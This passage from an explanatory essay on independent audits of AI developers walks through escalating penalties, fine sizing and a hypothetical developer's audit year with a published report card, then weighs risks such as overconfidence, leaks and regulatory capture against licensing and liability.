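2. The developer pays for extra surprise checks.
3. The regulator imposes a fine.
4. The developer may not release a more capable model until it fixes the problem.
5. The regulator suspends the model.

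An immediate danger would justify going straight to the last step. In other cases a mild first step gives staff less reason to hide a problem, and forging evidence should carry a much heavier penalty than the fault itself.

Fines must also be large enough to deter violations. If skipping a safeguard saves a company $5 million and inspectors have a 67% chance of noticing, the fine must exceed about $7.5 million to make skipping it unprofitable on average, ignoring any damage to the company's reputation. The maximum fines in Illinois are well below that.

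### A year at an invented developer

Tarn AI is an imaginary developer with 1,000 employees and one leading model. In January a public body picks an auditor for it at random and pays the fee from a levy. The auditor uses a published standard with six requirements, but keeps its test questions and the dates of ten surprise checks secret.

On each date the auditor sends a few hundred dangerous requests through ordinary customer accounts, so Tarn's staff can't give them special treatment. In March the auditor interviews 40 randomly chosen employees. Tarn releases a new model in May, which triggers an extra review, and the auditor confirms that Tarn released the same version it had tested.

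The auditor finds nothing wrong in the first three surprise checks. In the fourth, in June, it finds the biological weapons filter off for business customers. Tarn's logs show that the filter was off on 31 of the previous 150 days, usually after a software update. Nobody had noticed. Four random checks had about a 60% chance of catching a fault that common, so they could easily have missed it. Tarn fixes the filter within two days and pays for five extra checks.

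In September a second team repeats the work on two requirements without seeing the first team's conclusions. The teams agree about security but disagree about how well Tarn controls the models it uses internally. In November Tarn gets ten working days to correct the draft. It argues that the filter fault affected few customers, and the auditor records the objection but keeps the finding. The government receives the full report, and the public gets this report card:

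| Requirement | Result | Published finding | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | Not met before June, met since | Filter was off for business customers on 31 of 150 days, but on at all 11 later checks | Next change to the filter |
| Testing before release | Met | Tarn ran every test it had promised on the version it released | Next major release |
| Security of model weights | Met | Both teams agreed; only the government receives the details | 12 months, or sooner after a break-in |
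| Control of internal models | Auditors disagree | Engineers twice bypassed the approval rules; one team considered this minor | New review within three months |
| Freedom to raise concerns | Met | 37 of 40 interviewees knew how to report a concern confidentially | 12 months |
| Reporting of incidents | Met | Tarn reported all three known incidents on time | 12 months |

If the filter fails again next year, Tarn will face a fine. An overall grade of "good" would have hidden both the filter fault and the disagreement between the auditors.

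### What could go wrong, and would something else work better?

A clean report could make people too confident. Suppose 20% of developers are careless, and auditors pass every careful developer but also 40% of the careless ones. A developer that passes then has a 9% chance of being careless (0.08 / 0.88), down from 20%. But a customer who takes a pass as proof of safety may drop other precautions and end up worse off than without the audit. Expiry dates and a clear list of what the auditor did not check would help, though only readers who look beyond the result will notice them.

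Every auditor with inside access is another person who could leak secrets or have a laptop stolen. Companies already manage this risk when they show confidential files to accountants or potential buyers. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving auditors monitored devices and splitting the most sensitive material among different people. These measures can't remove the risk, so auditors should have to show why a question needs deep access before they are given it.

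A publicly controlled inspectorate can still be captured. A government that wants its national champions to succeed may pressure the inspectorate, and officials may hope for jobs in the industry. Brundage and colleagues propose that the body overseeing auditors should have several sources of funding, board members from outside both AI and auditing, and possibly members appointed by other governments. Adding more countries to the board would make it harder for any one of them to control, but would also slow its decisions.

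The cost of audits is a problem for smaller companies. A $5 million audit would take 1% of revenue from a developer earning $500 million but only 0.05% from one earning $10 billion. A levy in proportion to revenue would share the cost more fairly, and the smallest companies could be exempt. But a small company can build a dangerous model, especially one specialised in biology, and an exemption based only on size could let such a model go unaudited. Regulators could require a narrower audit of these companies, limited to the dangerous ability.

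A fixed standard may also hold back better methods, as when some English headteachers discouraged teaching that might not fit inspectors' criteria. An AI standard could set goals, such as keeping criminals from stealing a model, and let developers show that a new method achieves them. Auditors would then have to use more judgement, and lenient ones would have more room to excuse bad practice. Yearly revisions and paired audits would reduce both problems but not solve them.

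Some people would prefer licensing, in which a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a powerful model. Licensing can prevent harm that an inspector would discover too late, but it could also delay useful models and protect established companies from new rivals. The licensing body would still need reliable evidence about each developer, so it would face the same problems of staged tests and auditors who depend on the companies they audit.

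Legal liability would instead make developers pay for the harm they cause and let them work out the best way to prevent it. That works fairly well when harms are common, traceable and small enough for the developer to pay for. But if a company worth $20 billion causes $200 billion of damage, it can pay at most a tenth of that, so it has too little reason to prevent it. Victims may also struggle to prove which model was responsible. Audit records could help them in court, and the threat of lawsuits could make developers take audit findings more seriously.

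Fear of liability could also lead auditors to refuse to examine the riskiest systems, because an audit firm is much smaller than the companies it audits and one lawsuit could ruin it. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as victims can still hold someone responsible for harm the audit should have covered.
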